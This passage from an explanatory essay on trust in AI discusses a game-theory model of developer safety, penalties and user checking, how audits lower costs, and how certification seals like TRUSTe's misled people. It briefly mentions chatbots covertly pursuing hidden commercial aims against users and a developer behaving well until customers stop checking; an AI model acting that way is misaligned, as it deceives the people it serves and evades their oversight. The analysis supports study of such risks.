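3. **Developers are safe and everybody uses their systems.** This can last when the penalty exceeds the cost of safety (*v* > *c*).

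The second outcome may be the most relevant to hidden commercial aims. A sponsored novel is usually decent, so the reader has little reason to leave and the shop has little reason to change. The first outcome can also persist, however large the penalty is, because a user gains nothing by being the first to try a technology that is still unsafe. A strict new law might therefore not quickly win back people who have stopped using a product.

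The researchers conclude that society needs both affordable checking and strong penalties, but in several of their simulations developers became fully safe when checking was cheap, even though the penalty was only 0.1, a fifth of the cost of safety. According to the equations, this can't last forever if checking costs anything, because when developers are safe, users who skip checking always do slightly better than those who check. Cheap checking can apparently keep developers safe for a long time, but a large enough penalty can do so even after people stop checking.

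Users who experiment also help keep AI systems safe. In another set of simulations, users and developers learned from their own experience and sometimes tried a strategy at random. When they did this 10% of the time, 56% of developers kept their systems safe, even though each check reduced a user's payoff by 2, half of what a user gains from a safe system. Random experiments probably kept some users checking who would otherwise have stopped.

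#### Applying the model to audits

The model assumes that the authorities catch and penalize every use of an unsafe system. If they catch only a share *q* of violations and impose a fine *F*, the expected penalty is *q* × *F*, so the fine must exceed *c*/*q* to deter a violation that saves *c*. If a developer saves $20 million a year by breaking its promises and has a one in ten chance of being caught, the fine must exceed $200 million. With a maximum fine of $1 million per violation, the total could reach $200 million only if the authorities proved at least 200 violations. Audits make a given fine more effective by raising the chance of detection.

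Audits can also make checking much cheaper for users. In the model, each user pays for her own checks, but if ten million people rely on one published audit that costs $1 million, the cost is ten cents per person. For this reason, Bashir and colleagues recommend accessible audits, standardised documentation and independent evaluations.

The model assumes that developers are either always safe or always unsafe, but a real one might behave well until customers relax and then begin steering them. A customer who checks a quarter of the time would need about four purchases, on average, to notice the change. The model also assumes that a check reveals the truth, but most people in the hidden-aim experiments didn't notice that a chatbot was working against them. And the researchers chose the payoffs instead of measuring them, so the 11% threshold is illustrative and doesn't predict how many real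 users need to check.

### When a seal becomes another cue

People can accept an audit seal as uncritically as they accept a friendly tone. The earlier Bayes' rule example showed that a pass means little if the auditor also passes most untrustworthy systems. Website seals show that this can happen in practice.

Benjamin Edelman, an economist, compared certified and uncertified websites in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009). Sites with a certificate from TRUSTe, then the best-known issuer of privacy seals, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. TRUSTe did little to verify that sites deserved trust, and a dishonest site gains more than an honest one from looking respectable. A competing scheme, BBBOnline, had somewhat stricter requirements, and sites with its seal were slightly more likely to be trustworthy than sites without it.

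In 2014, the US Federal Trade Commission accused TRUSTe of failing to carry out more than 1,000 of the yearly reviews it had promised for websites that displayed its seal. Visitors saw the same seal whether or not anyone had done the review. A customer who distrusted the seal would have judged it more accurately than one who relied on it, but she would have looked needlessly suspicious at the time.

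Knowles and Richards make a similar distinction for AI. They think certification can build trust if it rests on a genuine audit, but that a multitude of self-awarded certificates will damage trust. They advise certified companies to emphasise how rigorous the process was, but a company with a lenient auditor can make the same claim, so customers need something harder to fake. One possibility is a public list of companies that failed the audit or lost their certification, which would show whether the auditor ever fails anyone.

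People may also read too much into an accurate seal. An auditor might confirm that the bookshop stores customers' messages securely, and a customer might take the seal to mean that the recommendations are impartial. The interviews by Scharowski and colleagues suggest that people separate some of these matters, since labels eased their concerns about data more than their doubts about performance. But a small badge leaves little room to explain what the auditor tested. "Privacy audit passed" would mislead fewer people than "trustworthy AI". A claim such as "an independent auditor found no paid recommendations in 5,000 test conversations in June 2026" would be better still, because it says what was tested and when, so another organisation could repeat the test and check whether the claim is false.

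Even with an audit, the customer has to trust the auditor, or someone who watches the auditor. O'Neill accepts that there will always be another checker to trust, because people with complete guarantees wouldn't need trust. The practical aim is to make false claims too risky to be worth making, by giving enough people the means and motive to find them.

Researchers could test whether seals improve trust calibration by giving some participants a chatbot with a strict auditor's seal and others a chatbot with a seal its maker had invented. Each participant could take a little time to look up what the seal meant before deciding whether to follow the chatbot's advice with real money at stake. If people followed both chatbots equally often, the difference between the seals would not be affecting their decisions. If those who looked up the seal avoided the chatbot with the invented one, researchers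 could then test how easy the lookup has to be before most people do it.
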